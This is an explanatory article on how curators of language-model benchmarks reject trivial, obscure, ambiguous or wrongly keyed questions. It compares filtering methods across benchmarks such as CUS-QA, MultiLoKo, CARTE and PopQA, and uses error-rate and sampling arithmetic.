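# Rejecting trivial and obscure questions when building language-model benchmarks: criteria, error rates and who decides

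## What question filtering is and what it protects

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that researchers use to measure and compare language models. Question filtering is the stage of building a benchmark at which people decide which candidate questions to keep, repair or reject. They reject many, including questions about facts known worldwide, questions about facts almost nobody knows, and questions whose recorded answer is wrong or whose wording allows several answers.

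*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 100 critical studies, points out that developers use benchmark scores to market new models. Regulators have begun to rely on scores too. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing a systemic risk. A bad question affects the scores used for both purposes, and few people who read a score look at the questions.

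### Items, answer keys and validity

An item is one benchmark question together with its answer key and any answer options. The answer key is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. Eriksson and colleagues list "reference", "gold" and "ground truth" as other names that machine-learning researchers use for it. Despite these names, the key can be wrong, because it is only what somebody wrote down. A model that gives the true answer to an item with a wrong key loses the point. A metric turns the results on all the items into a single figure, often a percentage.

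Validity is the degree to which that figure measures what people say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine the validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They use the psychologists' term, construct validity, and divide each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In their example, GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

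The three parts don't always match. GSM8K's problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model could reason well and still lose points through a multiplication error. GSM8K's makers anticipated this and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues judge the benchmark generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but are warier of using the score to make claims about "logical reasoning". Validity is therefore a property of the claim someone makes from a score, so the same thousand items can support one claim but not another.

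Filtering affects validity because a benchmark's items are a sample of the items that could have been written, and every rejection changes that sample. Filtering can affect validity even when nobody makes a mistake. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, which is sensible for students, but a model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

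In their review, 46.2% of the benchmarks used stated rules to select at least some items, and 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid. These percentages are best treated as rough, because agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 on the 46 papers that two of them coded, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### The usual order of work

Builders first decide what they want to measure. They then gather source material, which may be encyclopedia pages, school exams, websites or an older benchmark. Annotators, whom the team pays or recruits, write questions from this material. They follow annotation guidelines, which are written instructions that define an acceptable question. Reviewers check the questions and correct or reject those that fall short. The curators, who are responsible for what goes into the benchmark, then release the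 set. Somebody audits it later, often after several years, and finds faults that got through.

Teams vary the order, and some skip steps. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle for programming benchmarks: design, construction, evaluation, analysis and release. Filtering happens during construction, after raw data is collected and before a final round of validation. The cycle in *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) continues past release into maintenance and eventual retirement. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues want curators to keep a channel open for reports of problems and to label a new version whenever they remove faulty prompts. Without the label, people will compare scores on the old and trimmed sets as if the sets were the same.

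Cao and colleagues surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that about 46% had gone through no quality check, whether by hand or by running the code. The survey relied on papers and released files, so the 46% may well include benchmarks whose teams checked their items but didn't report it. The number of manually checked benchmarks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025, partly because more benchmarks were published.

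Poor records are a problem beyond code. Eriksson and colleagues report from earlier studies that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark dataset was created. Official guidance is also new. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on draft practices for benchmark evaluations. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge". The draft's three main parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, but not filtering raw questions to build one.

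### How one team filtered its questions

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example because its builders had to reject questions for being too famous as well as too obscure. The benchmark is designed to test whether language models know things that are common knowledge in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but largely unknown abroad. Its builders argue that most widely used question sets concentrate on globally known facts, while the people who use these models also want to know about local geography, politics and culture.

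The team recruited 26 annotators, all native speakers who had grown up in the country concerned and were university students living in the Czech Republic at the time. A web tool showed each annotator a random Wikipedia page from a pool of pages that were about things located in the country or existed only in the local language. The annotator could use the page, skip it or follow its links. When annotators found a suitable fact, they wrote a question and an answer in the local language and translated both into English. As a rough threshold, the guidelines suggested facts that at least ten thousand people know. If the page had a photograph, the team encouraged a second question about it.

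Annotators found most of the pages behind the dataset's questions by browsing rather than through the random draw. Only 15% to 33% of the questions, depending on the country and the type of question, came from pages in the pool. The students had therefore done much of the selecting, based on their own sense of what was worth asking, before any reviewer saw a question. The team paid for 319 hours and collected 4,999 questions. That is under four minutes for each, including the search for a page and the translation, so some poor questions were bound to turn up.

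Members of the research team then checked every question and answer by hand against the guidelines. They rejected a question if it concerned a globally known fact, was too obscure, contained a factual error or had unclear phrasing. They discarded 22% of the questions, which left 3,904, and corrected 8% of the items, mostly to fix typing and grammar errors. The share discarded varied by country and question type, and they report a single figure for all four grounds.

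Among the questions that the team accepted are "Which Prague metro line is the oldest?" (the C line) and "In what year did the Battle of White Mountain take place?" (1620). For each ground of rejection, an invented question shows what a reviewer would be looking for:

| Ground for rejection | Invented example | Why a reviewer would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Globally known fact | What is the capital of Czechia? Key: Prague | People in many countries can answer it |
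| Too obscure | Who was deputy mayor of Kopřivnice in 1931? | Hardly anyone in Czechia could answer it |
| Factual error | In what year did the Battle of White Mountain take place? Key: 1618 | The battle took place in 1620 |
| Unclear phrasing | Which metro line is the oldest? Key: the C line | The key is right for Prague, but Kyiv has a metro too |

### Faults and mismatches

The four grounds involve two sorts of judgement, though they look alike on a reviewer's form. A wrong answer key and an unclear question are faults whatever the benchmark is for. If the key gives 1618 as the date of the battle, a model that knows the correct date loses the point and a model that has learned the same mistake gains it. Similarly, a model that takes the metro question to be about Kyiv can give a true answer and still fail.

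The metro question could be a good one for researchers who want to test whether a model notices that a question is ambiguous. But they would have to change the key from "the C line" so that a request for clarification counts as correct.

A clear question with a correct key can still be unsuited to a benchmark's purpose. "What is the capital of Czechia?" doesn't belong in a benchmark of knowledge that stays within one country, but it would suit a quick check of whether a small model has learned basic geography. The same applies to obscure questions. The question about the deputy mayor is no use for measuring what Czechs commonly know, but it might be excellent for testing a system that looks up documents before it answers, because the model is unlikely to have the answer in memory.

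CUS-QA can test what a model has retained or, when the model is given source passages, mostly how well it uses them. Libovický and colleagues suggest using it to test look-up systems, since all the information was on Wikipedia in late 2024, and they ran a small trial. On the Slovak text questions in the development half of the dataset, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B scored about 45% from memory and about 77% when it also received passages from the Slovak Wikipedia. A reviewer who rejects a question as too obscure is assuming that the benchmark is meant to test memory.

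The checklist that Bean and colleagues drew up for benchmark builders covers both judgements by asking them to verify the "quality and relevance" of all items. Roughly, this means looking for faults in the questions and for mismatches between the questions and the benchmark. A reviewer who doubts the date of a battle can check it in a reference book and correct the answer key. But if a question is too easy because Prague is so famous, rewording won't help, so the reviewer has to drop it or find another benchmark for it. Deciding that a fact is too famous or too obscure also requires some idea of who knows what, which is much harder to look up than a date.

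The distinction also matters to anyone who reuses a filtered set for a new purpose. They can keep the earlier team's decisions about faulty questions, but they have to decide again which questions are too well known or too obscure. They may want to restore some of the discarded questions, which is possible only if the first team kept them and recorded why it rejected each one.

### What was thrown out and what is left in

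The rejection rate is the share of candidate items that curators discard. For CUS-QA it is 22%. Users of a benchmark need to know the residual error rate, which is the share of faulty items among those that remain. A high rejection rate does not prove that the finished benchmark is good, because it describes only the discarded items.

A benchmark's rejection rate is little help in estimating how many bad questions remain in it. Suppose that two teams each collect 1,000 questions and each discard 220, all of them bad, for a rejection rate of 22%. The first team's annotators were careful and wrote 250 bad questions, so 30 remain among the 780 it publishes, or about 4%. The second team's annotators were careless and wrote 500, so 280 remain, more than a third of its benchmark. Reviewers also make false rejections, discarding sound questions by mistake, which raises the rejection rate without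 removing any bad questions.

Small errors remain even after a careful check. Among the 18 text questions that Libovický and colleagues print as examples, one refers to "OMG gin" in Czech but "OMFG gin" in the English translation. Another asks which international award a Ukrainian writer received, and the answer key gives "For the best musical composition", which is what the award was for, not its name. The first error is probably harmless, since the distillery is the same either way. The second could cause a model that names the award correctly to be marked wrong. The team chose these examples as illustrations, so estimating an error rate for the whole set would require rechecking a random sample of the 3,904 items.

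Errors left in a benchmark's answer keys matter more as models improve, because a stronger model makes fewer real mistakes and the wrong keys account for a larger share of its apparent ones. On the Czech text questions in the test half of CUS-QA, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 83% when graded by another model, so it missed about 17%. If 4% of the answer keys were wrong and GPT-5 gave the true answer to every one of those questions, nearly a quarter of its apparent mistakes would be due to wrong keys.

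## Rejecting questions about facts known worldwide

Curators who want to keep globally known facts out of a test of local knowledge can seldom look up how many foreigners know a fact, so they use indirect evidence. Some rate how famous the topic is. Others check whether the answer depends on the place, look for facts in sources that outsiders seldom read, or ask a language model whether a question is generic. CUS-QA's reviewers relied on their own sense of what foreigners know. All of these methods take less work than the direct test, which is to ask people in other countries the question.

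Specialist tests have the same problem. A question about the chemical formula of water would reveal little about how much chemistry a model knows.

### Rating topics on a scale

MultiLoKo is a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, with 500 questions written separately for each language. The source paragraphs came from top-rated Wikipedia pages for each locale (a language and the place where people speak it). Before anyone wrote a question, annotators rated each paragraph's topic from 1 (extremely local) to 5 (famous around the world). MultiLoKo gives two different cut-offs for these ratings, and the last two columns of the table show what each would do.

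| Rating | Kind of topic | Examples | Cut-off in the main text | Cut-off in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obscure outside one town or community | Local radio stations, events in a small town's past | Keep | Drop |
| 2 | Of interest mainly within a region or country | Provincial politicians, regional cuisine | Keep | Drop |
| 3 | Well known in one country, little known abroad | National politicians and media figures, big domestic companies | Keep | Drop |
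| 4 | Familiar in several countries | Celebrities with some international reach | Drop | Keep |
| 5 | Famous almost everywhere | Cristiano Ronaldo, Apple | Drop | Keep |

The builders say in the main text of their paper that they dropped topics rated above 3, but in the appendix they say they dropped those rated 3 or lower. Only the first version fits the scale. Under the second, annotators for a benchmark meant to be locally relevant would have written questions about Ronaldo and Apple and none about national politicians or regional food. The native speakers who later checked each question for local relevance would then have had to reject much of what they received.

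The appendix probably contains a slip. The builders call the score a "locality rating", which suggests that a high score means a very local topic, but on their scale it means the opposite. Anyone who borrows such a scale should give annotators the descriptions as well as the numbers, and read a few of the topics that were kept to check that the cut-off was applied in the right direction.

Even the version that fits removes only famous topics. It keeps those rated 1, many of which may be too obscure to be useful.

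### Putting another place in the question

Whether a fact is too widely known depends on the group the benchmark is about. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,132 multiple-choice questions, tests knowledge of the 13 regions of metropolitan France, so a fact that everyone in France knows is already too general for it.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the candidate questions from French documents and was told to name a territory in every question. A model can follow that instruction by attaching a region's name to a national fact. Two volunteers checked 1,092 of the 4,354 candidates, and one of their most frequent complaints was that a question was about the whole of France.

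Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then screened the remaining questions by scoring each from 1 to 5 for regional specificity, with 5 the most local. Its instructions included a substitution test, in which the judge puts another French region in the question. If the question is still valid with the same answer, it should not get a 5.

One question in the finished benchmark asks which industry was overrepresented among mid-sized companies around Oyonnax, in eastern France, in 2011. The answer is plastics. If the question named Saint-Nazaire, a shipbuilding port on the Atlantic coast, plastics would no longer be a convincing answer, and shipbuilding, one of the wrong options for Oyonnax, would be a much better one. The question passes because its answer depends on the place.

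The invented question "From what age has education been compulsory in Normandy since 2019?" fails. Its answer, three, would be the same for Brittany or Corsica because the law covers the whole country, so someone could answer correctly without knowing anything about Normandy.

A question that fails the test can still be kept. The instructions give a 4 to a well-formed question about France as a whole, and they tell the judge to filter the set but give no cut-off score. The finished benchmark includes 141 national questions with their own tag.

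The substitution test can also miss facts that belong to a single place but are famous elsewhere. Another question in the benchmark asks which forest in Ille-et-Vilaine, a part of Brittany, legend connects with King Arthur and the tomb of Merlin. The answer is Brocéliande, and no other region would fit the question. But many people who have never been to Brittany know Brocéliande from Arthurian stories, and at least 80% of the 32 open-weight models that Almeida Carneiro and colleagues ran chose it.

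For this reason, the judge also had to give a score of 4 or less to any question that someone could answer using only general knowledge about France. This again required the judge to estimate who knows what. The substitution test is most useful for catching questions in which the place name doesn't affect the answer.

*Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, also uses questions whose answers depend on place, but does so to reveal which place a model assumes. Its 2,156 questions in 12 languages cover laws, dates, measurements and other facts that vary from place to place, and they don't name the place. A question with the same answer everywhere would be useless for this purpose, however few people knew the answer.

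### Choosing sources that outsiders seldom read

Curators can also try to avoid globally known facts before anyone writes a question. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues collected documents from French institutions rather than use quiz questions from the internet, because those mostly cover widely known information. This wasn't enough, since the volunteers still complained about national questions.

Another approach is to look for Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, as CUS-QA did for part of its pool. Wikipedia links each article to its counterparts in other languages, so a program can find those with none. A subject with no article in another language is probably little known abroad.

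The one-language rule is a rough guide and can go wrong in both directions. Applied strictly, it would exclude the Battle of White Mountain, which has articles in many languages, even though Czechs learn its date at school and most foreigners never hear of it. (CUS-QA also accepted pages about anything located in the country, so the battle would still qualify.) The rule can also exclude a village only because a program generated an article about it in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, as it did for a vast number of places. In the other direction, many one-language pages are about minor officials and small villages, so the rule tends to replace famous subjects with obscure ones.

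For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose whole collections of sources instead of single pages. Their annotators drew on the National Diet Library of Japan, the French legal website Legifrance, the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, websites about folklore and other sources for 1,064 questions in 11 language groups. These are good places to find facts that are rare in English, but Legifrance also publishes the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which people learn about worldwide.

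Chen and colleagues also required the fact itself to be "deeply tied to a particular cultural context", and inspectors fluent in the language checked each question for this. The check is needed because choosing local sources makes a local question more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

### Asking a model whether a question is generic

In *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026) use a language model for most of that reading. Their system, CuCu, turns South Korea's national social studies curriculum into open-ended questions and answers. The output is mainly for training models, but a benchmark team could use the same filter.

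The 357 learning outcomes from the curriculum each had a learning objective and a description of what students should achieve. Solar Pro 2, a Korean model, wrote a question for each one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether the question fitted the Korean cultural and social context, reflected typical Korean ways of thinking, was more than a generic universal question, and was meaningfully grounded in Korea. It returned true or false with a brief reason.

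The filter removed "What are the general causes of colonialism?", "What are the pros and cons of democracy?" and a question about where to invest during inflation. People in any country could ask these questions and would expect much the same answers. The filter kept a question about how Korean society and culture changed under Japanese colonial rule, and who led the movements of the time.

Yoo and colleagues write that they "filter out" 158 learning outcomes, but their arithmetic shows that they kept 158 and discarded the other 199 of the 357, or 56%. Each outcome led to 18 versions of its question, because there were three paraphrases, each in six forms (three Korean wordings and three translations). The dataset has 2,844 questions, which is 158 times 18.

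In a smaller run, they replaced GPT-4o with GLM-5.1, an openly licensed model, and produced 616 questions at four per outcome, which implies 154 outcomes. The similar totals suggest that the two judges were about equally strict, but don't show that they rejected the same questions.

As evidence that the dataset is about Korea, Yoo and colleagues measured how much its topics differed from those of a general-purpose question set in Korean, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The accepted questions scored 0.807 and the rejected ones 0.343. Some of this gap may come from wording, because the accepted questions in this comparison all named Korea explicitly.

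Three of the authors considered whether each of the 158 outcomes the model had accepted as Korean would work for another country. They judged that 118, about three quarters, needed only a culturally sensitive translation. Another 35 needed changes to names and expressions, and 5, all concerning North Korea, could not be adapted.

This doesn't mean that the 118 are about globally known facts. One accepted question asks what South Korea's National Assembly, executive and judiciary each do. The same question about France would have a different answer, so it would pass a substitution test. Another asks how low birth rates, ageing and digitalisation affect daily life in South Korea, and how people should adapt. Much of a good answer would also suit Japan or Italy. A few such questions do little harm in training data, but in a benchmark, a model could do well on them without knowing much about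 Korea.

CuCu's judge did not have to estimate how many foreigners know the answer. A question asking what year Japanese rule over Korea ended would probably pass because it is specific to Korea, even though anyone who knows when the Second World War ended could answer it.

### Known topics and known facts

The weakness of rating topics is that a question asks for one fact, and the fame of the topic is a poor guide to how many people know that fact. Both kinds of mismatch occur in questions about Czechia:

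| | Fact known in many countries | Fact known mainly in Czechia |
|---|---|---|
| **Famous topic** | What is the capital of Czechia? (Prague) | Which Prague metro line is the oldest? (the C line) |
| **Little-known topic** | Which founder of psychoanalysis came from the Moravian town of Příbor? (Sigmund Freud) | Which maker of lorries has its headquarters in Kopřivnice? (Tatra) |

On MultiLoKo's scale, a paragraph about Prague would probably get a 4 or 5, and the builders would drop it before anyone could write the metro question. A paragraph about Příbor would get a 1 or 2 and stay, so an annotator could write the question about Freud. A model can answer that question if it knows who founded psychoanalysis, even if it knows nothing about Příbor.

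MultiLoKo's later review doesn't reliably catch this, because reviewers again judge whether the topic is locally relevant, and Příbor is. Rating paragraphs is still a useful first step because it saves annotators from writing questions about Apple. But a team that rates only paragraphs will reject some good questions and accept some that only look local.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning for which more than 350 researchers contributed material. Items in the part they wrote directly in each language consist of a prompt and two possible solutions. One of the project's main authors, a native English speaker, read English translations and marked the culturally specific items. An item counted as specific if it concerned a particular holiday, tradition or saying, if its solution probably varied by region, or if it contained a word that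 doesn't translate well into English, such as the name of a dish. Items the contributors had already marked as specific kept that label.

The builders report that many of the marked items don't require any knowledge of the dish or tradition they mention, because the rest of the text gives the answer away. They don't say how many. In an invented example, a bowl of svíčková, a Czech beef dish, is too hot to eat, and the two options are to let it stand for a few minutes or put it back in the oven. The item would be marked because it names the dish, but anyone who knows that hot food cools down can pick the right solution.

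The marking was a deliberately coarse filter to help the builders choose more culturally specific items for the final set, and borderline cases generally got the label. In the final set of 100 items per language, the label applies to 100% of the Czech items and 13% of the Slovak ones. The two countries are neighbours and share so much history that they are unlikely to differ that much in how distinctive their everyday life is. The difference probably has more to do with who wrote the items and how they approached the task.

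A simple check would have caught the svíčková item. The reviewer replaces the local word with a made-up one and tries to answer. If the right solution is still obvious, the item doesn't test local knowledge. For a factual question, the reviewer can cross out the local details and check whether the rest is enough to answer it, as "Which founder of psychoanalysis...?" is. Some curators instead discard questions that language models answer correctly, but this can also remove questions about truly local facts, because a model may have learned them.

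*Global PIQA* also dropped items that were both generic and extremely easy, such as one about whether heated water becomes hot or cold. It kept some generic items, including some that were deliberately written that way.

### When a globally known fact should stay

A model may score low on local questions because it doesn't know the local facts or because it understands the language poorly. Questions that don't depend on local knowledge help to distinguish these causes.

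The *Global PIQA* team wrote a second set of 103 questions with as few references to local customs as possible and translated it into 131 language varieties. In Lingala, a language of Central Africa, the best model scored 92% on the translated questions but 72% on those written by Lingala speakers. The team takes this as a sign that models handle the language better than the culture. In Ekpeye, spoken in Nigeria, the best score on the translated questions was about a third, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A poor score on local Ekpeye questions would therefore reveal little about cultural knowledge, because the models barely handle the language.

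The comparison is imperfect because the translated questions have four options and the local ones two, and *Global PIQA* acknowledges that the local sets vary a good deal in difficulty. Lingala's drop is more striking because guessing is easier with two options, but some of it could still come from harder questions.

The 141 national questions in CARTE can also serve as a comparison set. When the 32 open-weight models answered without worked examples, 25 did better on the national questions than on those about any single region. Luciole-23B, the strongest of the 32, got 88.7% of the national questions right and 75.6% of the whole benchmark. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, because institutions and government, the subject on which the models scored highest, accounts for 18% of the national questions and only 7% of the full set.

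Questions about local common knowledge should also stay, even if everyone in the country can answer them. MSQA has an easy tier for widely shared cultural common sense, so its results can show whether a model lacks the basics of a culture or only the finer details. Many of these questions may be hard for people who didn't grow up with the culture.

Curators who keep globally known facts need to tag them and report their scores separately. In CARTE, the effect on the total is small because national questions make up less than 5% of the set. Without them, Luciole-23B's score would fall from 75.6% to about 75.0%. If a third of the questions had been national and the model's accuracy on each kind had stayed the same, it would have scored almost 80%. A reader who saw only the total could have mistaken the increase for better regional knowledge.

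## Rejecting questions that are too obscure

Removing famous facts from a test of local knowledge leaves a larger share of facts that hardly anyone knows. A model that misses those questions may still know as much about the country as most people who live there. A fact counts as obscure when so few people know it, even within the group the benchmark is about, that it doesn't serve the benchmark's purpose. Some benchmarks collect rare facts deliberately, so a team has to define the purpose before deciding which facts are too obscure.

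Curators have several ways of drawing the line, and each measures something different.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A stated number of people who should know the fact | A reviewer's guess at how many do | Whether the guess is right |
| Page views and other popularity counts | How much attention the subject gets | How many people know this fact about it |
| A flag for trivia | One annotator's view of what is out of scope | A common standard, unless the guidelines define one |
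| Excluding little-known people and small places | Whether the name is likely to mean anything to outsiders | Well-known facts about small places |
| Asking local people to answer | The share of respondents who know | Very rare knowledge, unless the sample is huge |

### A stated number of people

Libovický and colleagues intended CUS-QA's rough guide of 10,000 people to represent a substantial portion of each country's population. In Czechia, which has about 10.9 million people, 10,000 is about 0.09% of the population, which few people would call substantial. Slovakia has about half as many people, so the same number is nearly 0.2% of its population, making the guide about twice as demanding there.

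The number works better for catching extreme cases. An annotator can often think of a group that knows a fact and estimate its size. Czech schools have roughly 100,000 pupils in each year group, so if one in ten remembers the date of the Battle of White Mountain, a single year group is enough to reach 10,000. A question asking who was deputy mayor of Kopřivnice in 1931 fails, because only a few local historians are likely to know the name.

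A count also doesn't distinguish knowledge spread across a country from knowledge concentrated in one town. If half of Kopřivnice's about 20,000 inhabitants can name the current mayor, the fact passes, even if nobody in Prague has heard of the mayor. That may be fine for a benchmark that covers local life in many towns, but not for one that covers what Czechs commonly know. A limit such as "one adult in ten, across the whole country" would exclude the mayor.

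### Why a panel of reviewers can't check the number

Nine annotators wrote the Czech questions for CUS-QA. Suppose that nine people chosen at random in Czechia try to answer a question about a fact that exactly 10,000 people there know. Each has a 99.908% chance of not knowing it, so the chance that none of them knows it is 0.99908⁹, or about 99.2%. They would almost certainly fail too if only ten people in the country knew the fact. Their failure is therefore almost no evidence of which side of the threshold a fact is on.

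An ordinary opinion survey wouldn't settle whether a fact is too obscure either. Among 1,000 respondents, the expected number who know the fact is 0.9, and there is a 40% chance that nobody does. A team would need about 3,300 respondents to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The 10,000-person guide can help annotators think about how widely a fact is known, but nobody can check afterwards whether they applied it correctly.

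The simpler rule of rejecting any question that none of the reviewers can answer discards many sound questions. If one adult in five knows a fact, the chance that nobody on a randomly chosen panel of five knows it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the rule would reject about 330 out of 1,000 such questions. The table gives the chance that nobody on a randomly chosen panel knows the answer.

| Share of adults who know the fact | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 | Panel of 100 |
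|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (10,000 people in Czechia) | 99.5% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

Real panels usually do worse than this because reviewers are rarely a random sample. People of similar age and education, such as CUS-QA's student annotators, tend to know the same things, so nine students together recognise fewer topics than nine randomly chosen adults would. All nine could easily be unfamiliar with a television series that most Czechs over 50 remember.

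The opposite rule keeps a question if any reviewer knows the answer. A reviewer who grew up in Kopřivnice may therefore keep a question about the town that almost no other Czech could answer. Reviewers who have already seen the answer may also overestimate how many people know it.

### Page views and other popularity counts

Benchmark builders can measure obscurity with a popularity count that a program fetches, instead of relying on a reviewer's guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, a 2022 paper, introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a database of facts. Its builders took 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and put each subject's name into a question template. They then recorded each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views.

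The builders used page views to estimate how often people discuss a subject on the web, and therefore how often a model is likely to have read about it. Counting mentions in the training data would have required enormous amounts of computing, and the developers of some models, including GPT-3, had not released that data. Page views worked fairly well, since nearly all the models did better on popular subjects than on unpopular ones.

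Page views are an imperfect measure of what people know. People look up what they don't know and seldom look up what everyone around them knows. A death in the news can multiply a page's views for a month. Views of the Czech Wikipedia also include readers in Slovakia, where most people can read Czech, and leave out Czechs who use the English edition.

The bigger problem with page views, as with topic ratings, is that they measure how popular a subject is, not how well known a particular fact about it is. A question about who was deputy mayor of Prague in 1931 would pass a page-view minimum because many people read about Prague. PopQA's results also varied with the kind of fact. Models often named the right country for an obscure subject, probably because they could guess it from clues such as the subject's name, but their accuracy in naming a film's director depended much more on the film's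 popularity.

*Head-to-Tail* (2023) partly addresses this by ranking kinds of fact, as well as subjects, by popularity. It divides each ranking into a head (the most popular), a torso and a tail. The popularity of a kind of fact is the number of entries of that kind in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Of 9,132 general questions, 8,610 fell into the tail and 72 into the head, so the builders merged the head with the torso to have enough questions to compare.

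This second count doesn't measure how well known a fact is either. Dates of birth are a very common kind of fact because databases list them for huge numbers of people, but hardly anyone knows when a minor poet was born. *Head-to-Tail* also notes that the rarer kinds of fact often concern famous subjects, so the two rankings are not independent.

The Parametric test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which measures what models can recall without searching, uses another kind of popularity. Its builders started with questions that many users had shown interest in. This favoured popular and therefore easy topics, so they picked the least frequent topics from those that qualified. One of the resulting questions is who played the harmonica on the theme tune of the American television series *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan).

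People's interest in a question is good evidence that the answer matters to somebody, but poor evidence that many people know it, since people usually ask because they don't know. Choosing questions by interest therefore suits a benchmark of what users want from a model better than one of common knowledge.

### Flags for trivia

*URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) left the decision to individual annotators. The benchmark has 26,389 multiple-choice questions in Urdu, about half of them from Pakistani school examinations. Two annotators answered each examination question, and either could remove it by flagging it as out of scope, a category that covered "hyper-local trivia", sectarian content and matters of opinion.

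Marking a question "unsure" also removed it. The guidelines encouraged annotators to use Google or Wikipedia and to spend 15 to 30 seconds on each question. They were to choose "unsure" if about a minute of searching didn't settle the answer, or if the question required specialist background they couldn't quickly acquire, such as obscure regional history.

This second rule, a time limit on searching, is a poor test of obscurity because it measures how easy an answer is to find online. If Kopřivnice's website lists its former officials, a one-minute search will find the deputy mayor of 1931, even if nobody alive remembers the name. But a custom that everyone in a mountain valley knows may not appear on any website. The time limit is still useful for checking answer keys with little effort.

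Of the 17,565 examination questions that entered annotation, Tabassum and colleagues removed 1,247 (7.1%) because annotators flagged them and another 243 (1.4%) because annotators marked them "unsure". They say the flagged questions mainly had scanning errors or malformed options, and they don't give a figure for trivia. Annotators had to attach a short note to each flag, so the team could probably still count the trivia questions. The other half of the benchmark came from exam-preparation websites, and the published list of removals shows no out-of-scope flags for those questions.

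Allowing one flag to remove a question makes the filter stricter than either annotator alone. If each has a 30% chance of flagging a borderline question and they decide independently, the question has a 51% chance of being removed. This strictness is reasonable when there are plenty of candidate questions, but it lets a vague term like "hyper-local" cause many false rejections.

Reviewers can judge examination questions by a better standard, the syllabus, because an examination board has already decided that pupils should know the answers. A syllabus shows only what schools intend to teach, and adults forget much of it, but two reviewers who consult the same one are likely to reach the same decision.

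### Little-known people and small places

In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe RegretBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model asks a useful question when a request is ambiguous and stops asking once the meaning is clear. They removed "What was the profession of Edward Andrews?" because it mainly tests whether a model has information about an obscure person. A model without that information is unlikely to detect that several people share the name.

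They also removed many questions about the population or location of small places, such as "What is the population of Rejowiec?", which asks about a place in Poland. The source documents might show that two places share a name, but the model sees only the question. They kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because forts often share names, so it is natural to ask which one the user means.

Ta and colleagues explain that the filter depends on more than fame. A question about a niche fact can stay if its ambiguity is easy to notice and a short clarifying question would resolve it. They rejected a question about the footballer Neymar because the name has one overwhelmingly likely meaning. They kept 4,836 of the 7,220 questions from their largest source after applying these and several other criteria.

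Obscurity matters here because it gives a model a second way to fail. If the model answers the Edward Andrews question badly, nobody can tell whether it is poor at clarification or lacks information about him. The same problem arises in tests of arithmetic or logic that mention obscure people.

RegretBench's ban on questions about small places would work badly in a benchmark of local knowledge. A team that copied the list of excluded subjects without considering the reason for it would reject the question about the lorry maker in Kopřivnice, which many Czechs could answer.

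### Asking people who live there

The direct way to test whether a question is too obscure is to ask people from the country to answer it without looking it up, but few teams do this on any scale. For MSQA, Chen and colleagues had native speakers check that the answer to every question was correct and culturally appropriate, but this doesn't show how many people could have given the answer from memory.

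A survey of 100 adults is far too small for CUS-QA's threshold, but it works well for a higher one. Suppose a team wants facts that at least 10% of adults know, and keeps a question if at least 10 of 100 randomly chosen adults answer it correctly. The team would have about a 0.2% chance of wrongly discarding a fact that 20% of adults know, and about a 3% chance of keeping a fact that only 5% know. For facts that close to 10% of adults know, the result would still depend on who happened to be sampled.

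Respondents should write their answers rather than choose from a list. If 20% know the answer to a question with four options and everyone else guesses at random, 40% will get it right. A team that has to use multiple choice can correct for guessing by subtracting 25 percentage points from the share of correct answers and dividing the result by 0.75.

Cost is the main obstacle to surveying people about each question. Asking 100 people about each of the 4,999 questions collected for CUS-QA would take about 500,000 answers. At ten seconds each, that is nearly 1,400 hours, more than four times the 319 hours the team paid for to collect the questions. Recruitment is also difficult, because paid online respondents may be younger and better educated than the population, and some will look up the answers.

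### Benchmarks that need rare facts

Rejecting obscure questions would defeat the purpose of some benchmarks. Popular subjects dominated the question sets that existed before PopQA, which made it hard to see what models knew about anything else. On the whole of PopQA, the strongest GPT-3 model tested got 35% right and the much smaller GPT-NeoX 20B got 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the scores were 19% and 16%. Larger models had mostly improved on popular subjects, and a benchmark without rare facts would have hidden this. The scores are out of date, since the models are from 2022 or earlier, but a team studying the same question today still needs rare facts.

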